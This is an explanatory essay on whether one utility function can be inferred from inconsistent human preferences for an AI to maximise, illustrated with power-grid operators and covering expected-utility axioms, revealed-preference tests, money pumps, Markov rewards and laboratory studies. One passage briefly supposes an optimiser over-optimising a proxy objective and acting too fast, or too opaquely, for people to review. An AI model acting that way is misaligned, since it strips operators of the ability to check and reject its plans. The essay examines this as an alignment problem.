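# Finding one utility function for an AI when human preferences are inconsistent

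## What it means to find one aligned utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose. Engineers use them to direct machines, since a program that can predict the results of its actions can take the action whose result has the highest number. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, combines these uses by inferring a utility function from people's choices and having an AI maximise it. The function would be "aligned" if maximising it gave people what they want. The proposal is difficult to carry out when the choices contradict each other, either because people disagree or because one person chooses differently at different times.

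### An overloaded power line

Suppose a line in a high-voltage grid is carrying more current than its rating allows. The wire heats up and stretches, and protective equipment will disconnect it unless somebody acts in time. An AI assistant in the control room has to recommend a remedy. The operators could switch a substation, which means changing how lines connect inside it to reroute power. They could redispatch a generator, paying it to produce less where the grid is congested. Or they could curtail a customer, such as a factory, by ordering it to draw less power. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues list all three among the measures grid engineers use today and describe a proposed assistant much like this one.

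Every remedy available to power grid operators has a drawback. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators over two half-shifts at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. Switching is the most common remedy, but it wears out equipment, and operators must check that the grid could still survive the loss of any single component (the "N-1" standard). Redispatch costs money, and it takes time because TenneT has to discuss it with outside companies. In one event, the forecasts had missed an overload, and the senior operator relieved it by isolating a pocket of the grid, a "quick and dirty" fix that temporarily raised the risk. Operators also bend the N-1 standard at times, loading the grid to as much as 120% of what the standard allows and accepting that certain failures would then cause an overload. Koster concludes that a single optimal solution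 rarely exists.

Suppose three operators, Anna, Bram and Carla, see the same overload on their screens. Anna would switch the substation, Bram would redispatch the generator and Carla would curtail the factory. The following week, Anna sees what looks like the same overload and chooses redispatch. An assistant that learns from operators has to handle inconsistent records like these.

"Operator" here means a person who directs or supervises an AI system and whose choices are evidence of what it should do. This includes the staff and labellers who steer a language model. It does not refer to companies like TenneT, which the power industry also calls operators.

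### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Anna prefers one option to another if she would pick it when both are available. She can have preferences between actions, such as switching and redispatch, and between outcomes, such as a compensation bill and a blackout. These are different kinds of preference because an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose that switching costs nothing further but leaves a 5% chance of a local blackout that evening, that redispatch leaves a 1% chance because the phone calls take time, and that curtailment is certain to work immediately. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The table shows the expected utility of each action for three made-up sets of utilities.

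| | Anna | Bram | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: line safe, no further cost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Utility: line safe, company pays a generator | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| Utility: line safe, factory loses half a shift | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Utility: local blackout | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Expected utility of switching | **95** | 95 | −5 |
| Expected utility of redispatch | 89.1 | **96.0** | 69.1 |
| Expected utility of curtailment | 70 | 70 | **70** |

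All three operators rank the four outcomes in the same order, but each ends up with a different action. Bram thinks the compensation hardly matters, and Carla dreads a blackout far more than the others do. So to recommend an action, an assistant would have to learn how strongly each operator prefers one outcome to another, as well as how they rank them.

Running a real grid takes a series of decisions, so engineers usually work with a reward function, which is a utility function broken into numbers for single steps that a learning system adds up over time. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, train their system on a simulated grid that moves in five-minute steps, 2,016 of them to a week. At each step, one of their reward functions squares the unused capacity of every line and adds up the squares, counting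 an overloaded line as zero. This sum includes no term for factories, and a system that maximises it will try to keep current away from the lines' limits.

What the system learns from the rewards is a policy, a rule that says what to do in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard way of scoring one. If *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *r*(*s*, *a*) the reward for taking that action there, then the value of following policy π from a starting situation *s* is

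V_π(s) = E_π [ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value, so which policy is best depends on *r*. The rules of chess supply *r* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has written equivalent rules for a control room.

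### Where the ambition came from

If nobody can write down the reward function, a machine may be able to infer it by watching people who already do the job well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed that problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). An observer can't see the reward function of a person or animal, so it has to be reconstructed from what they do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this task, which is still called inverse reinforcement learning, and defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

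They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Neither requires a complete account of what anyone cares about. Economists, who Rawat and Rust say developed closely related mathematics independently, don't need one either, because they infer preferences mainly to predict how people will respond when a tax or regulation changes. One such study estimated Danish car owners' preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars, and a utility function that covers cars is enough for that.

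Writers on AI safety later asked for much more. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a range of possible aims. In the narrowest case, the AI learns a person's immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. In the most ambitious case, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, the AI could rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. A narrow assistant in the control room would learn that Anna wants the line below its limit before the evening peak and would rather not send a crew out. An ambitious one would learn what Anna ultimately wants from an electricity system, and might reorganise the grid in ways she would never have thought of.

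Christiano found the ambitious version theoretically appealing but doubted that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of the cases it has to cover, such as how to balance one's own welfare against other people's. The narrow version looks tractable because, where preferences are inconsistent, the AI only has to do as well as a human would, plus any corrections humans would reliably recognise as improvements. The obvious objection is that this gives up most of what a very capable machine could offer, since its best plans may be ones no human would think of.

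Christiano replied that narrow goals cover more than they seem to. "Remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and better understanding what one wants are both narrow goals, and an AI could pursue them using all its abilities while the large questions stay open. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors and let them settle those questions themselves. This reply depends on the AI learning a robust version of a concept like "effective control", which may be easier than learning all of human values but is still difficult.

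The alignment researcher Rohin Shah stated the ambitious aim most clearly in *What is ambitious value learning?*. The AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The function has to capture what humans care about so well that an AI more capable than they are could make the world better for them than they could themselves. Imitating humans would not be enough, because an imitator can at best match the person it copies. Shah meant this to solve one part of the safety problem, which is defining the behaviour we want. He assumed unlimited computing power, so better hardware would not help if the idea failed. He also assumed unlimited data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and observe what happens.

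### Four questions in one

The question "Can we find the optimal utility function?" combines at least four questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

**Does one exist for a single person?** Anna chose switching one week and redispatch the next. No utility function can rank switching both above and below redispatch in the same situation. Sometimes the situations will have differed, for example because Anna was more tired or the wind forecast had changed. But if we count every moment as a new situation, we can fit some utility function to any behaviour, and we can't use that function to predict or recommend anything.

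Readers of Shah's essay debated this point in the comments. Shah suggested that one could in theory avoid the contradictions by ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and picking a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. A commenter replied that much of the ranking would consist of difficult judgement calls, and that nobody could describe a standard for getting them right. The commenter has a point, because Shah's construction shows only that a target could exist in principle. Somebody still has to produce the ranking, and inconsistent rankings were the original problem. Another commenter worried that different life experiences would give a person different values, so observing someone in many simulated lives would never yield one consistent function. Shah agreed that anyone who believes this has good reason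 to consider the whole framework doomed.

**Can data reveal it?** Suppose that Anna does have a stable utility function, the one in the table. The control-room log records what she did but not why. With her numbers, redispatch is the better choice if she puts the risk of a blackout after switching above about 11%, so her second choice may reflect a higher estimate of that risk rather than a change in values. It may also have been a mistake. To tell these explanations apart, the assistant needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's preferences, errors and biases produce the choices we observe. One reader of Shah's essay proposed learning first how people say they want their lives to go, and working out the rest from there. Shah pointed out that this too is an assumption about error, namely that people may be wrong about anything except that. This is a question of identifiability,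 meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one utility function.

**Can several people's functions become one?** Each operator in the table is perfectly consistent and the assistant knows all the numbers, but it still has to recommend one action. Redispatch has the highest average expected utility (about 85, against 70 for curtailment and 62 for switching). But the scale of Carla's numbers is arbitrary. If we rescale them to run from 0 to 100, as Anna's and Bram's do, her choices stay exactly the same, but switching now has the highest average, by 95 to 94.6. The assistant can't work out which scale is right from the three operators' choices. Aggregation, the combining of several people's preferences or utilities into one ranking or function, therefore needs a further principle to set the scale, and that principle will favour some people over others.

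**Is it safe to optimise the result?** A function can fit the evidence well and still omit something that matters, and a strong optimiser will then sacrifice whatever was omitted. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case. The researchers ran optimisation software over twelve hours on a test grid modelled on Germany's. It cut the value of its objective, which mainly represents cost, by 47.3%, using a plan with 76 switching actions. The researchers did not expect operators to accept the plan, because the objective was only a measurable proxy for what people care about and left out the work of carrying out and checking so many changes. People could review this plan and reject it, but they could not do that if an AI acted too fast for review or made plans nobody could follow.

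A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Anna might have a utility function that no one could identify from any log. An assistant might know three functions exactly and have no defensible way to merge them. A merged function that matches every recorded decision could still go badly wrong in a situation no operator has faced.

Engineers who need a working controller mostly do not wait to learn whether a true utility function exists or whether data could reveal it. They consult people who know the job, choose the objectives and weights by judgement, and adjust them when the results look wrong. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), for example, sets the coefficients of the reward function by hand so that its agents respect the grid's security limits and also take account of the cost of their actions. Gardner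 and colleagues deliberately penalise their software more for curtailing renewable energy than the curtailment actually costs, to reflect a priority. Designers of such an expert-designed utility function can set aside the questions of existence and discovery because they do not claim that it is the true one. They still have to decide whose judgement sets the weights, and to find out what a machine does when it optimises the resulting function.

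Some designers also do not commit to one set of weights. Lautenbacher and colleagues train a range of policies under different weightings so that operators can compare them and choose. GridOptions, a tool already in use at TenneT, similarly gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025).

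## When a person's choices fit a utility function

Anna's choices fit a utility function only if her preferences have a structure that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified in the 1940s. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Switching the substation, with its 5% chance of a blackout, was a lottery in this sense.

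### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem assumes four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains with everyday examples. A ≽ B means that a person likes A at least as much as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person may like both equally but may not be unable to compare them.
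- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. This rules out preference cycles.
- **Independence:** A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails".
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the person likes B exactly as much as pA + (1 − p)C. This rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

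Independence excludes some rules that sound sensible. Suppose Anna accepts any plan with at most a 2% risk of a blackout and takes the cheapest acceptable one. Plan X costs €10,000 and has no risk, while plan Y is free and has a 3% risk, so she picks X. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the weather will clear and the line will be safe at no cost, whichever plan she picked. The overall risk with Y falls to 1.5%, so Y becomes acceptable, and she picks it because it is cheaper. Her choice has reversed, although the chance of clear weather affects both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind, which maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another, can also violate continuity.

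If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

Continuity also lets us measure *u*. We can assign a utility of 100 to "line safe, no further cost" and 0 to "local blackout", then ask Anna what probability of the first outcome would make her like a lottery between the two exactly as much as paying a generator for certain. If she answers 90%, paying the generator has a utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

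The choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary. Any function *v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, describes the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, so rescaling Carla's numbers did not change her choices. Other transformations can change the preferences described. Squaring Bram's utilities keeps his four outcomes in the same order, but the expected utility of switching becomes 9,500 and that of redispatch about 9,315, so he would wrongly seem to prefer switching.

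The theorem assumes known probabilities, but Anna can only estimate the risk of a blackout. In the comments on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post about AI safety, one reader argued that the theorem therefore applies only in settings like casinos. Another replied that a single source of known probabilities, such as a fair coin, is enough to measure the rest. If Anna is indifferent between "A with probability 60%, otherwise B" and "A if the storm arrives, otherwise B", she treats the storm as 60% likely. The reply works as long as her beliefs and preferences are separate enough to measure one at a time.

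### Testing a finite record

The axioms cover every possible pair of lotteries, but no log of choices does. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found an exact test for finite data on the bundles of goods a person buys at various prices. Andrews (2026) sets out the test in *Revealed Rationality* as follows. If Anna bought bundle *x* when she could have afforded bundle *y*, her purchase directly reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. A chain of such preferences, for *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, reveals a preference for *x* over *z*. Her record satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference if, whenever it reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, she never bought *y* when *x* cost strictly less than *y*.

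Afriat proved that a record satisfies this axiom if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in every good, for which each purchase was the best she could afford. To find one, look for a utility *u_t* for each purchase *x_t* and a positive value λ_t for an extra euro at that time, such that for every pair of purchases

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

Here p_t · (x_s − x_t) is the extra cost of bundle *s* at the prices of purchase *t*. Under the inequality, the utility of bundle *s* can exceed that of bundle *t* by at most what that extra cost was worth to her. Given a solution, let U(x) be the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t) over all purchases *t*. Then no bundle she could have afforded at purchase *t* has a utility above u_t, the utility of what she bought.

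*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of a record of choices that does not fit a utility function. In a version adapted to the control room, with larger numbers, Anna spends €100,000 a week on standby cover from a gas plant and a battery.

| | Gas plant, per hour | Battery, per hour | Anna buys | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
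| Week 1 | €5,000 | €10,000 | 4 hours gas, 8 hours battery | €50,000 |
| Week 2 | €10,000 | €5,000 | 10 hours gas, 0 hours battery | €80,000 |

Each week Anna could have bought the other week's bundle and had money left over. She therefore ranked each bundle above the other, so no utility function that values extra cover fits her choices.

Real records often don't fit any utility function, so economists measure how far they fall short. They count a comparison only if the rejected bundle cost at most a fraction *e* of what the person spent. The critical cost efficiency index is the highest *e* (strictly, the upper limit of such values) at which the contradictions disappear. Anna's index is 0.8 because the week 2 comparison no longer counts below that level. Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that with an index of 0.95,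 some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that was more than about 5% cheaper.

Many studies instead say that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that waste has to be measured against some goal, and no utility function fits these choices. If the goal is only to own the same two bundles, Anna could have bought each at the other week's prices for €130,000, saving 35%. Echenique also compares two imaginary shoppers who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates every period, yet both score 0.8. Polisson and Quah think the index is not difficult to interpret, and Echenique recommends their wording. But Alice and Bob's equal scores are a good reason not to use the index to rank people by how stable their preferences are.

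A perfect score can also mean little. If one week's budget would buy everything another week's would and more, the two weeks can't contradict each other as long as Anna spends her whole budget. A log of such weeks would pass however erratic she was. More than one function can also fit the same record. The appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that all the functions that fit a record agree on how to rank two purchased bundles only where the record reveals a preference between them. An assistant that used one of these functions to rank other pairs would be guessing. Andrews adds that consistent choices can serve terrible goals, so passing the test is no evidence that a person or an AI system has good ones.

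### What a preference cycle costs

The money pump is the standard argument that a preference cycle is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a job offer from 1955. A candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige lowers the salary only a little, but prefers assistant to full because the salary is so much higher. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

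A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the $60 loss. Accepting the second swap would lead to the third, and so to the full professorship minus $60. The candidate prefers the assistant post to that, so can sensibly stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a real improvement.

However, the dean can rearrange the offers, and *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a sequence that defeats foresight:

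1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship. The negotiation ends.
2. If the candidate refuses, swap to the associate post for free. The negotiation ends.
3. If the candidate refuses again, swap to the assistant post for free, or keep the full professorship for free.

At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, so the candidate pays the $20, although refusing all three offers would have kept the same job without paying. If the candidate's preferences stay the same under small changes in money, a longer sequence of such offers can extract more than a million dollars.

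The candidate might try to escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer this means turning down a job the candidate prefers, for the sake of a plan that no longer serves any purpose. Candidates who change their preferences to match the plan do escape, but they do so by giving up their cyclic preferences, as the argument recommends.

The money pump argument does not show which preference to give up. Suppose Anna prefers switching to redispatch, redispatch to curtailment, and curtailment to switching. Reversing any one of these preferences makes her consistent, but each reversal puts a different remedy first. An assistant that "corrected" her would be choosing one of three utility functions for her.

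The classic argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone could prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C, which also violates transitivity. Gustafsson extends the argument by adding an option, A−, which is A minus a little money. Anyone indifferent between A and C should prefer C to A−, and if the loss is small enough, they still prefer A− to B. This gives a strict cycle of A−, B and C. The extension fails if the person cannot compare A and C at all, because they may then still not prefer C to A−. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* concludes that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are rationally permissible.

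### Options a person cannot compare

Suppose a graduate has no preference between a job as a lawyer and a job as a clarinettist. If she is indifferent, another €1,000 for the law job would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the extra money, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A gap can lead to a loss. The graduate might swap a law job with a €1,000 bonus for the orchestra job, and later swap that for the law job without the bonus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up €1,000 worse off. Nothing forces her to make the second swap, though, so Gustafsson designs a stricter sequence. With illustrative bonuses, the graduate can:

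1. take the law job with €1,000, or go on;
2. take the law job with nothing, or go on;
3. take the orchestra job with €1,000, or go on;
4. choose between the law job with €2,000 and the orchestra job with nothing.

At the last step she might pick either option. Going on at step 3 could therefore leave her with the orchestra job and no bonus, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the orchestra job with €1,000, so a cautious person stops there. That makes step 2 a choice between the law job with no bonus and the orchestra job with €1,000, and again she might pick either. Going on at step 1 could therefore leave her with the law job and no bonus, and it can't get her anything she prefers to the law job with €1,000. She stops at once and gets the law job with €1,000, although she could have had it with €2,000.

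This argument needs ten premises, including that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Without that premise, the graduate can follow a simple rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has refused the orchestra job with €1,000, so she won't take it with nothing, and she can safely go on to step 4 and collect the €2,000. Gustafsson answers that what she refused earlier is irrelevant by then. But following the rule never requires her to act against a preference, since at step 4 she prefers neither job. The candidate with the cycle could stick to a plan only by taking a less preferred job. Money pumps therefore give much weaker support to completeness than to the ban on cycles.

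Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems show any agent who does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject the idea that rationality requires maximising expected utility, partly because people may hold values that cannot be measured on a common scale. They suggest building AI tools whose preferences are consistent within a task without fitting one overall utility function.

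One reader of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defended a utility function as a compromise, since nothing could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences. Another described loving both children and chocolate. A parent is far more likely to want a break from the children than from chocolate, so the preference for chocolate is more consistent even though it matters less. An approximation that trusted steady preferences over fluctuating ones would seriously misjudge what this parent values.

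Bowling and colleagues defend the theorem differently, arguing that people can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. On this view, the many departures from the axioms that psychologists have documented in people's behaviour don't refute the theorem, but choices become a less direct guide to what people want.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Any behaviour fits some utility function if every moment counts as a new situation. Let *h* be a complete history of a person's life, and set U(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is what that person would do at that point, and 0 otherwise. Anna maximises this function whatever she does, even when she makes a mistake, and so does the candidate who keeps paying the dean. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* cites Shah's point that almost anything counts as a utility maximiser in this trivial sense.

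A commenter on the post tried to allow only reasonable utility functions, but tested several definitions of "reasonable" and found none that worked. Requiring simplicity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring the function to depend only on the present state of the world would exclude them too, since people care about the past and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that humans understand the function would exclude the utility function of an AI that served the values of octopuses.

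The axioms constrain choices only once we decide which options count as the same. Gustafsson discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to either child but would rather toss a coin. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it", no utility function fits her preferences, because a coin toss between two outcomes with a utility of 10 also has a utility of 10. Her preferences are consistent if "Abigail gets it fairly" and "Benjamin gets it fairly" are separate outcomes, each with a utility of 12.

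The candidate with cyclic preferences could use the same defence, claiming to dislike "the full professorship minus $20, when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson blocks this with a rule that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. On this view, a mother may reasonably care about fairness, but it is irrational to care about having been money-pumped for its own sake. The rule gives the axioms content, but applying it requires first judging what people may reasonably care about.

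Anyone who analyses a control-room log has to make similar judgements about which situations to treat as different. If Anna switched one week and redispatched the next because the wind forecast had changed, it makes sense to treat the two situations as different. But if the reason was tiredness, treating them as different builds the effects of tiredness into the fitted utility function as if they were her preferences.

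### What step-by-step rewards can express

Even consistent preferences may not fit the kind of reward function that engineers normally use, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

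A control-room version makes the reason visible. Suppose Anna wants the assistant to use the same remedy at the morning and evening peaks, so that crews know what to expect, and doesn't mind whether that is switching (S) or redispatch (R). Assume the morning remedy does not affect the evening situation. If *m* and *e* are the rewards for each remedy in the morning and evening, the four possible policies have these values:

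- S then S: m(S) + βe(S)
- R then R: m(R) + βe(R)
- S then R: m(S) + βe(R)
- R then S: m(R) + βe(S)

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so the two consistent policies can't both be better than the two mixed ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

Bowling and colleagues identified what is missing. A Markov reward exists exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, under which adding a step *t* to the start of a history *h* changes its utility according to

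u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step. The morning's step can therefore shrink the difference in utility between two evenings but never reverse it. Anna's preference does reverse, since she wants switching in the evening after switching in the morning and redispatch after redispatch.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. Sets whose policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one. When an environment is fully specified, their algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all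 of them. A function that captures Anna's wishes on one grid may therefore fail on another.

Designers can often solve the problem by changing what counts as the situation. If the evening's description includes the morning's remedy, a reward of 1 for repeating it expresses Anna's wish exactly. Including the whole history always works. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward for each step is the change in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history without it), because these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But the assistant then has to remember all of it. In the simulated grid described earlier, a week has 2,016 steps, and with only two possible actions at each step there are more than 10^600 possible histories. A log could record how Anna values only a tiny fraction of them, so designers have to decide which parts of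 the past the reward may depend on.

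## How consistent people are with themselves and with each other

Anna is an invented example, but researchers have given real people the same choice several times to see whether their answers change. It matters whether the contradictions in a record come from one person or several. An assistant could reasonably average Anna's choices over many evenings, but if it averaged hers with Bram's, it might recommend something neither of them would do.

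### Preference cycles in the laboratory

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for preference cycles in people's choices among five gambles. In 2007 dollars, the gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40, and each step down the list gave a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that a person may ignore the odds and take the bigger prize. The odds at the two ends of the list differ noticeably, so the same person may go by the odds when comparing those. That person would prefer each gamble to the next one down but the last gamble to the first, a cycle like that of the candidate who weighed salary against prestige. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. They compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember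 their answers.

People often answered the same question differently on different trials. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and by this rule some of his subjects had cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how the rule can mislead, using a professor who always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. The same thing could happen in the control room. Suppose the weather affects how Anna ranks her three remedies:

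| | Anna's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 10 calm evenings | switching, redispatch, curtailment |
| 10 windy evenings | redispatch, curtailment, switching |
| 10 frosty evenings | curtailment, switching, redispatch |

On 20 of the 30 evenings she prefers switching to redispatch, on 20 she prefers redispatch to curtailment, and on 20 she prefers curtailment to switching. These majority preferences form a cycle, although her preferences on each evening are transitive.

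Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. Let p(x, y) be the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y. Any such mixture must satisfy

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options, and with five options or fewer, any choices that satisfy all these inequalities fit some mixture. Anna just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Now take someone who chooses switching over redispatch 90% of the time and redispatch over curtailment 90% of the time. Each preference fails on at most 10% of occasions, so both hold on at least 80%, and on those occasions a transitive person also prefers switching to curtailment. If the person chooses switching over curtailment only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it.

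Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke at least one inequality, but sampling error could explain the violations of five of them. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had reached a similar result in 1985 using Tversky's own majority rule. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later works that cited Tversky's experiment as demonstrating intransitive or irrational choice.

They also reran the experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone. Besides Tversky's gambles, the students compared gambles of equal average value and gambles for prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student made three sets of choices, for a total of 54. Two sets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly, and chance alone could produce two or three such results at the usual 5% threshold. The test can detect violations. It caught 76.6% of a thousand simulated ones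 and found significant violations in four of 12 birds from an earlier experiment.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* lists several recent attempts that did not reproduce his pattern.

But passing this test does not require stable preferences. Someone who tossed a coin on every trial would pass easily, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. One student satisfied every inequality for the gambles of equal value. But Regenwetter and colleagues sorted that student's answers into 20 complete rounds and found that 49 of the 200 groups of three gambles formed cycles, about as many as the 50 expected from coin tossing. The same student had only 12 cycles when choosing between non-cash prizes. So an assistant is more likely to meet someone who ranks the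 same two options differently on different occasions than someone with a true cycle, especially when the options are close in value.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Professionals doing familiar work might be more consistent than students choosing between gambles. A European project called MUFASA tested this with 16 people from the Shannon air traffic control centre in Ireland (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*). Twelve were controllers handling aircraft in the cruise phase, three were training for that job and one worked in a tower.

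In the first week, the controllers handled short traffic scenes in a simulator. In each scene, two aircraft were on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other, which was too close. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, so the controller had to separate the pair by changing headings, speeds or both. The researchers designed four scenes and showed each one four times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that nobody would recognise the repeats.

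In the fourth week, the same controllers handled the scenes with what they believed was an automated assistant. Half of the 512 advisories actually repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half gave a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. In interviews afterwards, controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

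They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Still, they rejected a surprising number of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the web page of the follow-up project, gives the number as 61 of 256, or 23.8%, while Westin's dissertation gives 64, or 25%.

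It is tempting to read this as a measure of how often controllers change their minds, but several other things could have caused the rejections:

- **Bias against the source.** Controllers may distrust automation, or dislike advice from anyone.
- **Learning.** The manual runs always came first. A controller may have found a better solution since, or remembered the old one as a poor choice.
- **Instructions.** The researchers told controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict but not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.
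- **The display.** It showed what the assistant proposed but not why.
- **Imperfect copies.** In a later paper, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, say that some of the advisories combined a controller's repeated solutions into an average pattern instead of copying one exactly.

Controllers thought all the advice came from the same machine, so a general bias against automation can't explain why they preferred their own solutions to their colleagues'. That bias could still explain part of the 24%. Controllers also accepted more advisories in busy scenes (74.6%) than in quiet ones (57.0%), a gap about as large as the one between acceptance of their own solutions and of a colleague's. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, some of the acceptances are as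 poor evidence of their preferences as some of the rejections.

The researchers tested for source bias by telling five experienced Swedish controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left too few rejections to compare. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions did not differ between the two conditions. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The experiment suggests that the label affects people's opinions of advice, but it doesn't show whether the label caused any of the rejections at Shannon.

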